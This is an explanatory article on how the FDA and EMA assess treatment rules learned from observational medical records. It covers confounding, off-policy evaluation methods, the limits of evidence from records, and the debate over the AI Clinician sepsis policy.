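# How Regulators Judge Treatment Rules Learned from Observational Data

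## Treatment rules, past records and the legal tests

A treatment rule maps what clinicians know about a patient to the treatment they should give. It can be a line in a guideline or a computer model that turns forty laboratory values into a drug dose every four hours. Researchers now learn many such rules from records of what doctors did and how their patients fared. The agencies that judge medical products, chiefly the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), have had to decide how far to trust such evidence. Their experience also bears on artificial intelligence more broadly, because many AI systems learn how to act from records of past human decisions and must also be judged for fitness for use.

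### Rules, regimes and policies

Some rules cover a single decision. *Evaluation of clinical utility in emulated clinical trials* gives the example of guidelines for people who may have caught rabies from an animal. Those who only touched or fed the animal need no treatment, while those with riskier contact need more treatment. A long illness requires a series of decisions, each of which depends on how the last one turned out. A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of treatment rules, one for each decision point. In *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Wang and Tom (2026) describe these rules as tailored to a patient's evolving status.

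*Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (Norwood, Yau and colleagues, 2026) describes how the I-SPY2 trial studies treatment regimes with two decision points in high-risk breast cancer. The patient starts on an experimental drug. After about twelve weeks, her doctors use MRI scans and a biopsy to estimate the chance that the cancer has gone. If the chance is high enough, she may go straight to surgery. If she does not have surgery then, she moves to the best established therapy for her type of tumour, and then to rescue chemotherapy if that also falls short.

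Mahar, McGuinness and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of studies using observational data to optimise dynamic treatment regimens*, write a two-stage problem as O₁ → A₁ → O₂ → A₂ → Y. Here O₁ is what the doctors know at the start, A₁ the first treatment, O₂ what they observe afterwards, A₂ the second treatment and Y the final outcome. The history at the second decision, H₂, contains O₁, A₁ and O₂. Each rule dₖ maps the history Hₖ to a treatment Aₖ, and the regime is the pair (d₁, d₂). The value of a regime is the average outcome if every patient in the population followed it, and an optimal regime is one with the best value.

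Thall (2014), in *SMART Design, Conduct, and Analysis in Oncology*, argues that doctors have always tried a treatment, repeated it if it worked and switched if it did not. Statisticians sometimes call such a rule a treatment policy. "Policy" is also the standard word for much the same thing in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions lead to good outcomes.

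A program that learns a treatment policy usually cannot experiment on patients, so it works from logged decisions, which are records of past states, treatments and outcomes. Clinicians made all of these decisions without using the policy under study. The way they chose treatments is called the behaviour policy, and it depends on training, habit, local protocol and how the patient looks. Hardly anyone writes it down, so an analyst has to reconstruct it, usually as a set of probabilities (for example, doctors in this hospital give the drug to 80% of patients like this one). Off-policy evaluation uses data produced under the old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. It works only where the logs have coverage, meaning that doctors sometimes gave similar patients the treatment the new policy recommends.

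Mahar and colleagues found 63 studies up to October 2020 that used unrandomised data to evaluate or optimise dynamic treatment regimes, 27 of them in HIV. Only 18 were done mainly to answer a clinical question. The other 45 developed statistical methods and used patient data to demonstrate them.

### How a useful drug can look deadly

Logged treatment decisions are hard to learn from mainly because doctors have reasons for what they do. If those reasons also affect the outcome, a plain comparison of treated and untreated patients mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of the reasons. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. An invented example with a thousand patients shows how large the error can be.

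| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill (500) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Mildly ill (500) | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 48 (12%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 210 (42%) | 500 | 108 (21.6%) |

The drug lowers the death rate from 60% to 50% among the severely ill and from 12% to 10% among the mildly ill. Yet in the bottom row, treated patients die almost twice as often as untreated ones, because doctors gave the drug mostly to the severely ill, who were already more likely to die. Severe cases make up four-fifths of the treated group but only one-fifth of the untreated group.

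A program trained on these records without data on severity would estimate that the drug raises mortality, and its rule would withhold the drug from everyone. Mortality under this rule, as estimated from the same records, would be 21.6%, but actual mortality would be 36%. The doctors' own behaviour policy produced 318 deaths per thousand, or 31.8%, so the learned rule would appear to lower mortality substantially but would actually raise it. A model could predict deaths in this hospital rather well from who received the drug and still lead to exactly the wrong decisions about whom to treat.

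When the records include severity, analysts can adjust for it by comparing treated and untreated patients who are equally ill, then averaging the results over the whole population. Half the patients are severely ill and half mildly ill. If all of them received the drug, mortality would be ½ × 50% + ½ × 10% = 30%. If none did, it would be ½ × 60% + ½ × 12% = 36%. The adjusted figures correctly show that the drug prevents six deaths per hundred patients.

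That repair works only if someone recorded severity. If the doctors judged it by a patient's colour or breathing and never typed it in, the records contain only the bottom row of the table, and analysts cannot recover the rows above it. Mahar and colleagues state the general requirement that, without randomisation, analysts must have measured all the relevant confounders. Analysts cannot confirm from the data alone that they have done so. This problem is common in real records. *Estimating individualized treatment rules in longitudinal studies with covariate-driven observation times* uses British health records to develop a rule for choosing between two antidepressants. It has to correct for two such distortions, because patients' characteristics affected both which drug they received and how often anyone measured their progress.

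Randomisation prevents the problem. Suppose a coin toss had decided who got the drug. About 250 severely ill patients would have received it, and 125 of them would have died. About 250 mildly ill patients would also have received it, and 25 of them would have died. That makes 150 deaths among 500 treated patients, or 30%. By the same reckoning, 180 of the 500 untreated patients would have died, or 36%. The crude comparison now gives the right answer without adjustment, because the result of a coin toss does not depend on how ill the patient is. Nor does it depend on any other trait, including those that nobody thought to measure, so the two groups differ only in their treatment and by chance, and the chance differences shrink as a trial grows.

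Thall points out that patients in randomised trials drop out, miss doses or receive something other than their assigned treatment, often for reasons related to how ill they are, and that the trial data then come to resemble observational data. The people running a trial therefore have to preserve the fair comparison that randomisation provides at the start.

### The drug, the rule and the software

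Someone who has done the analysis properly and wants to put the result into practice might make any of three claims. People often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

The first is that the drug works on average. In the example, it lowers mortality by six percentage points, from 36% if nobody receives it to 30% if everyone does.

The second is that a rule for using the drug works, and the natural comparison is with what doctors already do. The rule "treat everyone" would reduce mortality from 31.8% to 30%. That gain of 1.8 points is less than a third of the drug's effect, because doctors were already giving the drug to most of the patients who stood to benefit most. The rule "treat nobody" would do harm, even though the drug is the same. A good rule can also exist for a drug that looks useless in an ordinary trial, because, as Wang and Tom note, a treatment with a negligible average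 effect may still help some subgroups.

The gap widens when there is more than one decision point. Thall gives an example in which the aim is a response within two stages of treatment. Drug a succeeds in 60% of patients at the first stage and drug b in 50%. But drug a is so harsh that when it fails, the follow-up drug c works in only 10% of patients, compared with 50% when drug b fails. Starting with drug a therefore succeeds in 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 64% of patients, and starting with drug b in 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 75%. A trial of the first-stage drugs alone would lead to the wrong choice, a mistake Thall says many oncologists make.

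The third claim is that software applying the rule works in a clinic. Suppose a program recommends the drug for everyone, and clinicians follow half of the recommendations that differ from what they would otherwise have done, in equal proportion for severe and mild cases. Mortality then falls only to 30.9%, so half of the rule's modest gain is lost. A late laboratory value, a wrong dose from the pharmacy or a nurse who has learned to dismiss the alert would each reduce the gain a little further. Detecting these losses requires a comparison of care with and without the software, because they would not appear in a study of the drug or of the rule on paper.

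### What the law requires of drugs and devices

The legal tests grew up around products, and they fit the first claim much better than the other two.

A US drug must have substantial evidence of effectiveness, a test Congress introduced in 1962 after years of hearings on how poorly companies had tested their products. The U.S. Code defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could conclude, "fairly and responsibly", that the drug will have its claimed effect under the conditions of use in its labelling. A control is a comparison that separates the drug's effect from everything else that might explain the outcome. *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, an FDA regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, calls for groups that are comparable on variables such as severity of disease, the variable missing from the bottom row of the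 table, and treats randomisation as the ordinary way to get them.

The ordinary design is not compulsory, and the regulation also recognises historical controls, meaning comparison with earlier patients. In its latest draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA states that an observational study can count as an adequate and well-controlled investigation. The law has never excluded evidence from past records, but the applicant must show that a study using them rules out the other explanations.

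The number of investigations a company needs is changing. For decades the FDA generally took the plural "investigations" in the statute to mean two. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one, together with confirmatory evidence. In February 2026 the head of the agency's biologics centre and its commissioner declared this the normal route in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). They listed real-world evidence, meaning clinical evidence from routinely collected data, among the acceptable kinds of confirmation. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former officials had raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. The draft guidance followed in June. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence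 of Effectiveness* (2026), read it as keeping the statutory standard but changing the default way of meeting it.

Practice changed before the announcements. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one. The new default is of limited help to someone seeking approval with past records, though, because one adequate and well-controlled investigation must still support the claim, and the FDA says in its draft that strong confirmatory evidence will generally come from related controlled trials. When the confirmatory evidence is weaker, the agency expects the single trial to be highly persuasive.

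The test for devices is looser, and software that applies a treatment rule is generally a device if the FDA regulates it at all. The riskiest devices require reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a device is effective if its use will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population. The evidence should come principally from well-controlled investigations, but the FDA may accept other valid scientific evidence, including partially controlled studies, studies without matched controls, well-documented case histories and experience with a device already on the market. Isolated case reports and unsupported opinion do not qualify.

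Many devices of moderate risk take an easier path called clearance. The company has to show the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company must show that its device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Because the test compares two devices, a company can sometimes pass without any study of whether patients fare better, so clearance on its own is poor evidence that software improves care.

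The European Union judges a medicine by its benefit-risk balance. An expert committee at the EMA weighs the therapeutic effects that a company has demonstrated against the risks, and the European Commission authorises the medicine if the balance is favourable. European rules call for controlled trials, randomised where possible, but don't specify how many. The US standard is worded differently, but the FDA must also find that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks before approving it. Under the FDA's draft guidance, greater risks may require a larger and more certain benefit.

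### The label, and where the regulator's reach ends

All of these judgements concern a product used in a stated way. For a drug, the label is the document that states which disease the drug is for, in which patients, at what dose and with what warnings. The FDA approves the drug only for those conditions of use. Some labels include simple treatment rules, such as a lower dose for patients with failing kidneys or an instruction to stop if liver tests worsen, and the FDA approves these along with the drug.

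The label limits the purposes for which the company may promote the drug, but it mostly does not limit how doctors prescribe it. Once a drug is on the market, a US physician may prescribe it for a different disease, at a different dose or in a combination that nobody has tested. This off-label use is legal and common, especially in cancer care and in children. Congress has forbidden the FDA by statute to interfere with a practitioner's choice of a legally marketed device for a patient, and the agency has long taken the same view of drugs. State licensing boards, malpractice courts, hospital committees and insurers oversee medical practice instead. However, the FDA does impose conditions on the use of a few dangerous drugs. For example, women who could become pregnant must take pregnancy tests before they can obtain isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects.

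A hospital that uses its own records to work out when to start a second blood-pressure drug in intensive care can adopt the resulting rule by a vote of its physicians. Nobody has to file an application, because the drugs are already approved and no company is seeking a label claim. The FDA is likely to become involved only if a company wants the rule in a drug's label, investigators test it in a way that significantly raises the risk to patients, or someone builds it into software. Congress has exempted some programs that only advise clinicians. The rules that regulators have examined are therefore an unusual sample, mostly tied to a new drug, a new dosing schedule or software for sale. Far more rules have gone into use on the judgement of the doctors who adopted them.

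## What can be proved about a rule from past records

A physicians' committee considering a rule learned from its hospital's charts needs to know how patients would have fared under it. The charts record outcomes only for the treatments that patients received, so estimating the value of a different rule requires assumptions, which statisticians have identified.

### The conditions, and which of them data can check

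One of the standard assumptions Wang and Tom list is consistency, which means that when a patient's actual treatment matches the one the rule would have given, the recorded outcome is the outcome the rule would have produced. Consistency fails when one label covers several treatments. For example, the system in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) chooses among five levels of a blood-pressure drug. The top level covers the highest quarter of non-zero doses, so patients recorded at that level did not all get the same treatment. Wang and Tom add the related assumption that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which vaccination against an infectious disease can violate.

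The next condition is no unmeasured confounding at any decision. Among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice must be unrelated to how each patient would fare under each treatment. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) consider this condition almost always false when the behaviour policy is unknown, because clinicians act partly on unrecorded information.

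The last condition is coverage. Let μ(a | h) be the probability that clinicians gave treatment a to a patient with history h, and let π(a | h) be the same probability under the new policy. Coverage requires μ(a | h) to be above zero wherever π(a | h) is.

Analysts can roughly check coverage by counting how often doctors gave each recommended treatment to similar patients, but they must decide who counts as similar, since no two patients share twenty laboratory values. They can check consistency in part by examining what each treatment label covers. Unmeasured confounding, however, may be undetectable in the records. For example, a hospital that used coin tosses to decide who received a deadly drug could have had exactly the same overall death rates as the invented hospital in the previous section, where the drug saved lives.

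A recorded confounder can also be lost later, because analysts often work from a simplified extract. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* that an extract may merge two patient histories only if both have the same ratio π/μ for every treatment that matters to the evaluation. This ratio is the rule's probability of giving a treatment divided by the doctors' probability of giving it. In the invented hospital, doctors treated 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, so the ratios for the rule "treat everyone" are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5. Because these differ, nobody can evaluate the rule from an extract that omits severity, even with more patients and even though the rule itself ignores severity.

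Outcomes go missing too, often for reasons related to the outcomes themselves. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, give the example of patients who skip a quality-of-life questionnaire because their symptoms have worsened. Their method infers the missing scores from the patient's later condition. It must also assume that, given the patient's current condition, treatment and score, whether the score was recorded is unrelated to the patient's future.

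### Three ways to calculate a rule's value

When the conditions hold, the g-formula expresses a rule's value in quantities that analysts can estimate from records. For two decisions, with O₁ → A₁ → O₂ → A₂ → Y as before, it is

V(d) = Σ P(o₁) × P(o₂ | o₁, a₁) × E[Y | o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂],

where a₁ and a₂ are the treatments that the rule selects and the sum runs over all values of o₁ and o₂. The analyst starts with patients as they arrive. Among those who received the rule's first treatment, the analyst finds how often each intermediate result followed. Among those who then received the rule's second treatment, the analyst takes the average outcome, and finally averages over all the paths. Thall's comparison of two cancer drugs by their success over two stages was a small calculation of this kind.

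Ordinary regression often fails here because O₂, the patient's condition at the second decision, depends on the first treatment and also influences the second. Holding O₂ fixed removes whatever part of the first treatment's effect works through it, but ignoring O₂ leaves the second treatment confounded. The g-formula avoids both errors by taking the decisions in order.

Analysts usually fit models for the pieces. Wang and Tom work backwards, first modelling the outcome given the full history, then using the predicted value as the outcome in the model for the previous decision. Machine-learning researchers call this method fitted Q-evaluation when the policy is given. Errors in the models for later decisions pass into the models for earlier ones. Wang and Tom also show that when the aim is to find the best regime, a correct linear model for the last decision can make a linear model for the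 previous one badly wrong.

Importance sampling does without a model of the outcome. It gives each patient the weight

w = ∏ₖ π(Aₖ | Hₖ) / μ(Aₖ | Hₖ),

the product over all decisions of the ratio just described. Under the three conditions, Namkoong and colleagues show, the average of w × Y over the records equals the policy's value. For a fixed rule the numerator is 1 or 0, so only patients whose treatment matched the rule at every decision count. For "treat everyone" in the invented hospital, the 200 deaths among treated severe cases count 1.25 times each and the 10 deaths among treated mild cases count 5 times each. That makes 300 deaths per thousand, the correct 30%.

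Two common variants reduce the method's instability. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. Per-decision weighting multiplies each intermediate result only by the ratios up to that point. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives the formulas for per-decision weighting. Per-decision weighting helps little when the only outcome is survival to discharge, because that outcome is still multiplied by all the ratios.

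A doubly robust estimator combines a model with weights. For one decision it is

V = (1/n) Σ [Q(Hᵢ, d(Hᵢ)) + wᵢ × (Yᵢ − Q(Hᵢ, Aᵢ))],

where Q is the model's predicted outcome. Suppose the model ignores severity and predicts that 42% of treated patients die. By itself it puts mortality under "treat everyone" at 420 per thousand. The weighted errors add 400 × 1.25 × (0.50 − 0.42) = 40 deaths for the severe cases and subtract 100 × 5 × (0.42 − 0.10) = 160 for the mild ones, which brings the total to the correct 300. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors cancel and the answer is again 300. If both ignore severity, every treated patient gets a weight of 2, the corrections cancel and the estimate stays at 420. The estimator therefore protects against a mistake in either the model or the weights, but not against a confounder missing from both.

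### How long sequences use up the patients

Weighting loses information. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², equals the number of patients when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 as a single patient's weight dominates. In the invented hospital, the 500 treated patients have an effective sample size of 1,000²/3,125 = 320, and a loss of that size is tolerable for one decision.

Fewer patients' care matches a rule throughout when there are more decisions. Suppose that 10,000 patients each face ten decisions and that doctors choose between two treatments as if by tossing a coin. Any fixed rule then matches the care of about 10,000/2¹⁰ ≈ 10 patients, each of whom represents 1,024. One death more or less among them changes the estimated mortality by ten percentage points. More patients match if doctors agree with the rule more often, but the number still shrinks as decisions are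 added.

| Agreement at each decision | Number of decisions | Patients out of 10,000 whose care matches the rule throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | about 10 |
| 90% | 10 | about 3,500 |
| 90% | 72 | about 5 |
| 99% | 72 | about 4,850 |

Seventy-two decisions amount to three days of hourly choices. The calculations assume that agreement at each decision is independent of agreement at the others, but in practice agreement tends to cluster. If doctors agreed with the rule 99% of the time for half the patients and 81% for the other half, the average would still be 90%, but about 2,400 patients would have treatment that matched the rule at all 72 decisions, nearly all of them from the first half. If those were the straightforward cases, almost nothing could be learned from the records about how well the rule works in difficult ones.

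Recent clinical papers report effective sample sizes close to these low predictions. Pei and colleagues tested their system on 500 held-out patients, who faced about ten decisions each with 25 possible treatments. The effective sample size was 1.9. One patient carried two-thirds of the total weight, even though the analysts had capped each ratio at 20 and the cap affected 47% of ratios. They also tested a much less ambitious policy, a network trained only to imitate the clinicians, against their estimate of the clinicians' behaviour, which came from a second network of the same design. Small disagreements between the two networks at each step were enough to reduce the effective sample size to 2.46 out of 500.

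Even a short sequence of treatment decisions can leave little data for judging a rule. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drug choices at two points in the care of 44,894 Korean stroke patients and found an effective sample size of about 94. Doctors had given one drug combination 35 times as often as the rarest alternative, so few patients had received the treatments chosen by a policy that favoured uncommon options.

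An estimator in this state can produce impossible values. Pei and colleagues scored outcomes between −1 and +1, but their doubly robust estimate for a policy that picks treatments at random was −1.50. Fitted Q-evaluation gave the same policy +0.40. Researchers often respond by looking for agreement between methods. In *EHR-MPC*, Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared importance sampling with simulated patients and treated agreement between the two as stronger evidence than either alone. Agreement helps guard against errors peculiar to one method, but not much against a missing confounder, because both methods learned from the same records.

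Evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors did is the dependable remedy, because records can support a precise evaluation of a modest change in practice far more easily than of a radical one. At a second hospital, Pei and colleagues blended each policy with the local clinicians' behaviour until its effective sample size passed a preset minimum. The estimates became more stable, but the advantage over clinicians was too small to distinguish from zero. Wei and colleagues' theoretical guarantee relies on a similar restriction. It assumes that the largest possible ratio between the new policy and the old one shrinks towards 1 as the decisions go on.

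### Treatments that doctors rarely gave

When doctors almost never gave a treatment to a certain kind of patient, a model can still predict the outcome, but the prediction comes from the model's assumptions. For example, researchers built ICU-Sepsis, a simulated ward for comparing treatment rules, from intensive-care records. It covers 17,825 combinations of patient condition and treatment, but only 2,238 occurred often enough in the records for the researchers to estimate what happened next. For every other combination, the simulator by default uses the average of its estimates for that condition's well-recorded treatments.

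*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) compares this default with an alternative in which every rarely recorded treatment kills the patient. A policy that picks treatments at random achieves 78% survival under the default, about the same as the clinicians, but 1% under the alternative. Most of the 78% therefore came from the fill-in rule, which was not based on any patient's outcome.

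Alif and colleagues propose reporting an interval for each policy. For the lower end, they assume that rarely given treatments are fatal, and for the upper end, that these treatments are no better than the average of the common ones. One policy certifiably beats another only if its lower end exceeds the other's upper end. Among comparisons involving at least one policy that used rare treatments, 46% passed this test. When they instead assumed for the upper end that rare treatments could be as good as possible, only 6.6% passed, and none of the 19 policies they had fixed in advance certifiably beat even random choice.

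Reporting intervals changes which policies look attractive. A policy that uses only well-recorded treatments has a single value, while one that relies on rare treatments has a wide interval, even if its default score is good. But the intervals assume that the well-recorded combinations were identified correctly and that the description of the patient is adequate. In a simulator where the truth was known, hiding whether patients had diabetes raised the share of "certified" comparisons that were wrong from 7.5% to 44%.

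### How much hidden confounding would it take?

Analysts can calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. The simplest such measure is the E-value, which is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) for a risk ratio RR above 1. If a confounder has the same risk ratio with treatment as with outcome, the E-value is the smallest that ratio could be for the confounder to fully explain the observed association. In the invented hospital, the crude risk ratio for death was 42/21.6 = 1.94, so the E-value is 3.3. Severe illness was four times as common among treated patients and multiplied the risk of death by five. Both ratios exceed 3.3, and differences in severity of this size are quite ordinary, so an E-value of 3.3 offers little reassurance.

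Rhee's stroke study shows a further limit on what past records can prove. In one analysis, a learned policy beat the doctors by 0.0101 on the study's outcome scale, with an E-value of 18.37. The result would have remained statistically significant after correction for the 14 outcome measures that Rhee tried. Rhee then subtracted from each patient's outcome the part a model could predict from their condition on arrival, and the gain fell to 0.0025, indistinguishable from zero. Rhee concludes that the outcome measure had reflected how ill patients were at the start, a source of bias that the E-value does not assess.

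Subtracting a prediction made on arrival changes the true value of every policy by the same amount, so the gain should hardly have moved if the models were accurate. Its collapse therefore suggests errors in the fitted models, although the revised outcome also dropped separate terms for death and good recovery. To calculate the E-value, Rhee converted the gain divided by its standard error into a risk ratio, a conversion Rhee calls non-standard. With this method, a more precise estimate gets a larger E-value even if the confounding is no weaker.

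A more direct approach is to put bounds on a policy's value. The widest bounds assume only that outcomes lie in a known range. In the invented hospital, 210 of the 500 treated patients died, and nobody knows how many of the 500 untreated patients would have died with the drug. Mortality under "treat everyone" could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 71%. For "treat nobody", the range is 10.8% to 60.8%. These ranges don't depend on a model, but they overlap too much to show which rule is better.

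To get narrower bounds, analysts assume a limit on how far hidden factors can shift doctors' choices. They find the rule's best and worst values consistent with the records under that limit, then relax it until the rule no longer clearly beats the alternative. Clinicians can then debate whether hidden factors are likely to have that much influence. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under such a model the estimates converge on the true bounds as data accumulate. The gap between the bounds remains because the exact value cannot be recovered from confounded records, however many there are.

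Errors from hidden factors also compound over long sequences. If hidden factors could make each ratio wrong by 10%, a patient's weight could be wrong by a factor of 2.6 after ten decisions and more than 900 after 72. Namkoong and colleagues found that even slight confounding at every decision can heavily bias the estimates. They obtained useful bounds by assuming that confounding affects only one decision, such as the first choice of antibiotics for a patient with sepsis. That choice may depend on unrecorded illnesses, whereas later care follows protocols based on recorded measurements. This assumption is plausible for some hospitals, but someone who knows how doctors on the ward work has to defend it. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) instead assumes that hidden factors vary independently from one period to the next, and gets sharper lower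 bounds by using knowledge of how patients' conditions change.

### Guarantees with a stated confidence

A regulator may care more about a lower bound on a rule's performance than about the best estimate. High-confidence off-policy evaluation calculates a bound that is correct in a chosen share of datasets, such as 95%, provided the conditions hold and the treatment probabilities are known. A simple version uses Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin grows with the largest possible weight. With 10,000 patients and ten treatment decisions each made by coin flip, weights reach 1,024, and the lower bound on survival is about 1,250 percentage points below the estimate. Shrinking that margin to five points would take about 630 million patients.

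Better methods exist. In this example all the matching patients have equal weight, so an analyst can treat them as a small sample. If eight of the ten survived, survival under the rule is at least 49% with 95% confidence. That bound is valid, but few committees would change practice because of it. Alif and colleagues had the same problem in simulations with 2,000 to 10,000 hospital stays. Their valid 95% bounds always contained the true value, but they covered at least 94% of the possible range and could not certify any comparison. Resampling the data gave narrower intervals than these bounds and led to fewer wrong claims than plain estimates did, but there was no proof that the stated confidence was right.

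### Picking the best of many policies

All these calculations become too optimistic when researchers use the same data to choose a rule and to evaluate it. Suppose 100 rules would each give 70% survival, and their estimates are independent with a standard error of three points. The best-looking rule will appear to give about 77.5%, only because it has the highest of the 100 estimates. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Inference on the Best Policies with Many Covariates* (2022) corrects for it in a study of fundraising appeals. After the correction, the evidence no longer supported the second-best strategy, which was to ask donors for 25% more than their largest past gift.

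The usual precaution is to choose the policy on one set of patients and evaluate it on another. This works with importance sampling when the treatment probabilities are known, but it may fail with a fitted outcome model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrates this by simulating the assignment of refugees to cities so that no policy could do better than chance. Standard model-based evaluation still reported employment gains of about 60%, and the problem persisted when separate models, trained on separate data, were used to choose and evaluate the policy. Models of the same kind tend to make the same mistakes where data are sparse, and optimisation favours the cases in which those mistakes look like benefits. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from learned policies, all but two had used model-based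 evaluation.

These simulated gains do not prove that the published ones were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, one of the refugee-matching teams established gains using new estimates that did not depend on an outcome model. But medical studies are exposed to the same bias. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that values taken from the model that had chosen the policy were 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separately fitted evaluation.

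Researchers can also consider the later evaluation when they choose a rule. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes choosing a rule whose improvement is likely to be confirmed by a later test on held-out patients, even if another rule has a higher estimated value. In medicine, this would usually favour rules that match the care many patients already received.

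### What a guarantee from records asserts

Past records can show, with 95% confidence, that a rule would have achieved at least a certain survival rate among the recorded patients, if three assumptions hold. The records must include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes, each treatment label must mean one thing, and doctors must have given the recommended treatments often enough. The 95% accounts for chance variation between samples. It does not account for the possibility that the records omit something that influenced both choices and outcomes, and collecting more of the same records does not make that less likely. Applying the result to next year's patients, or to another hospital, also requires assuming that those patients and their care are similar to those in the records.

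Records give firmer grounds for rejecting a claim about a rule than for accepting one. They can show that the rule relies on treatments hardly anyone received, that its apparent success depends on two patients, or that mild confounding would reverse the result. A committee can act on any of these findings without assuming the records are complete.

Much more can be proved when a coin toss or a computer program chose the treatments using only recorded inputs and with recorded probabilities, because no hidden reasons influenced the choice and nobody has to guess μ. Someone still has to verify the log, since Namkoong and colleagues note that automated systems at technology companies often depend on inputs that nobody stored. A guarantee computed from ordinary charts assumes away hidden confounding, the chief alternative explanation an applicant would have to rule out for the FDA.

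## Sepsis policies learned from hospital records

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body reacts badly to an infection. Besides treating the infection, doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Nobody knows the best balance between the two, so practice varies widely, and intensive care units record treatment in detail. Sepsis has therefore become a popular problem in offline reinforcement learning, which learns policies from logged decisions alone.

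### How the AI Clinician learned to dose

The best-known attempt is *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built a policy from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups, called states. The researchers defined five dose levels each for fluids and vasopressors, one for no dose and four for the quartiles of the doses doctors had given, which makes 25 possible treatment combinations.

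For each state and treatment, the researchers counted how often patients moved to each of the other states over the next four hours, dropping transitions that occurred fewer than five times. A stay scored +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no points for improvement along the way. A standard algorithm then found the treatment with the highest expected score in each state.

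The researchers repeated this process 500 times with different samples and clusterings. They scored each policy by weighted importance sampling on held-out Boston patients and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound. In the outside hospitals, this policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It would have given less fluid than the doctors did and more vasopressor, using vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

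Converting these scores into deaths shows the size of the claimed benefit. If a share m of patients die, the average score is about 100 − 200m, so 84.5 corresponds to mortality of just under 8%. The conversion is rough because the method slightly discounts later outcomes. It puts mortality under the doctors at 21.6%, but 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. Against either figure, the policy would more than halve deaths, using drugs that every intensive care unit already stocks. Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts to find new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed. They wrote more cautiously that even a small reduction in mortality would be valuable, and called for prospective trials. Imperial College London publicized the work in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

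### Doing nothing scored better than the doctors

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, based their main objection on a graph in the paper they were criticizing. In that graph, a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 runs.

The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They explained that evaluating a policy of doing nothing with importance sampling in effect discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI policy could not benefit in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

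Their explanation of the odd result is correct, but by giving it they concede most of the objection. Every policy's score depends on the patients whose care happened to match it, and for one policy the weights corrected for this so badly that giving no treatment ranked above treating patients. The AI policy recommends different doses, but that does not show that the correction worked for it. With enough patients, the weights would correct the scores, because the few very sick patients whose care matched the policy would count for more. A small sample may contain no such patients.

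The developers had tried to keep more patients in the calculation by scoring a softened policy, which picks the recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 treatments 1% of the time. This helps less than it might appear to, because if the 1% is spread evenly over those 24, a single departure from the recommendation still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal.

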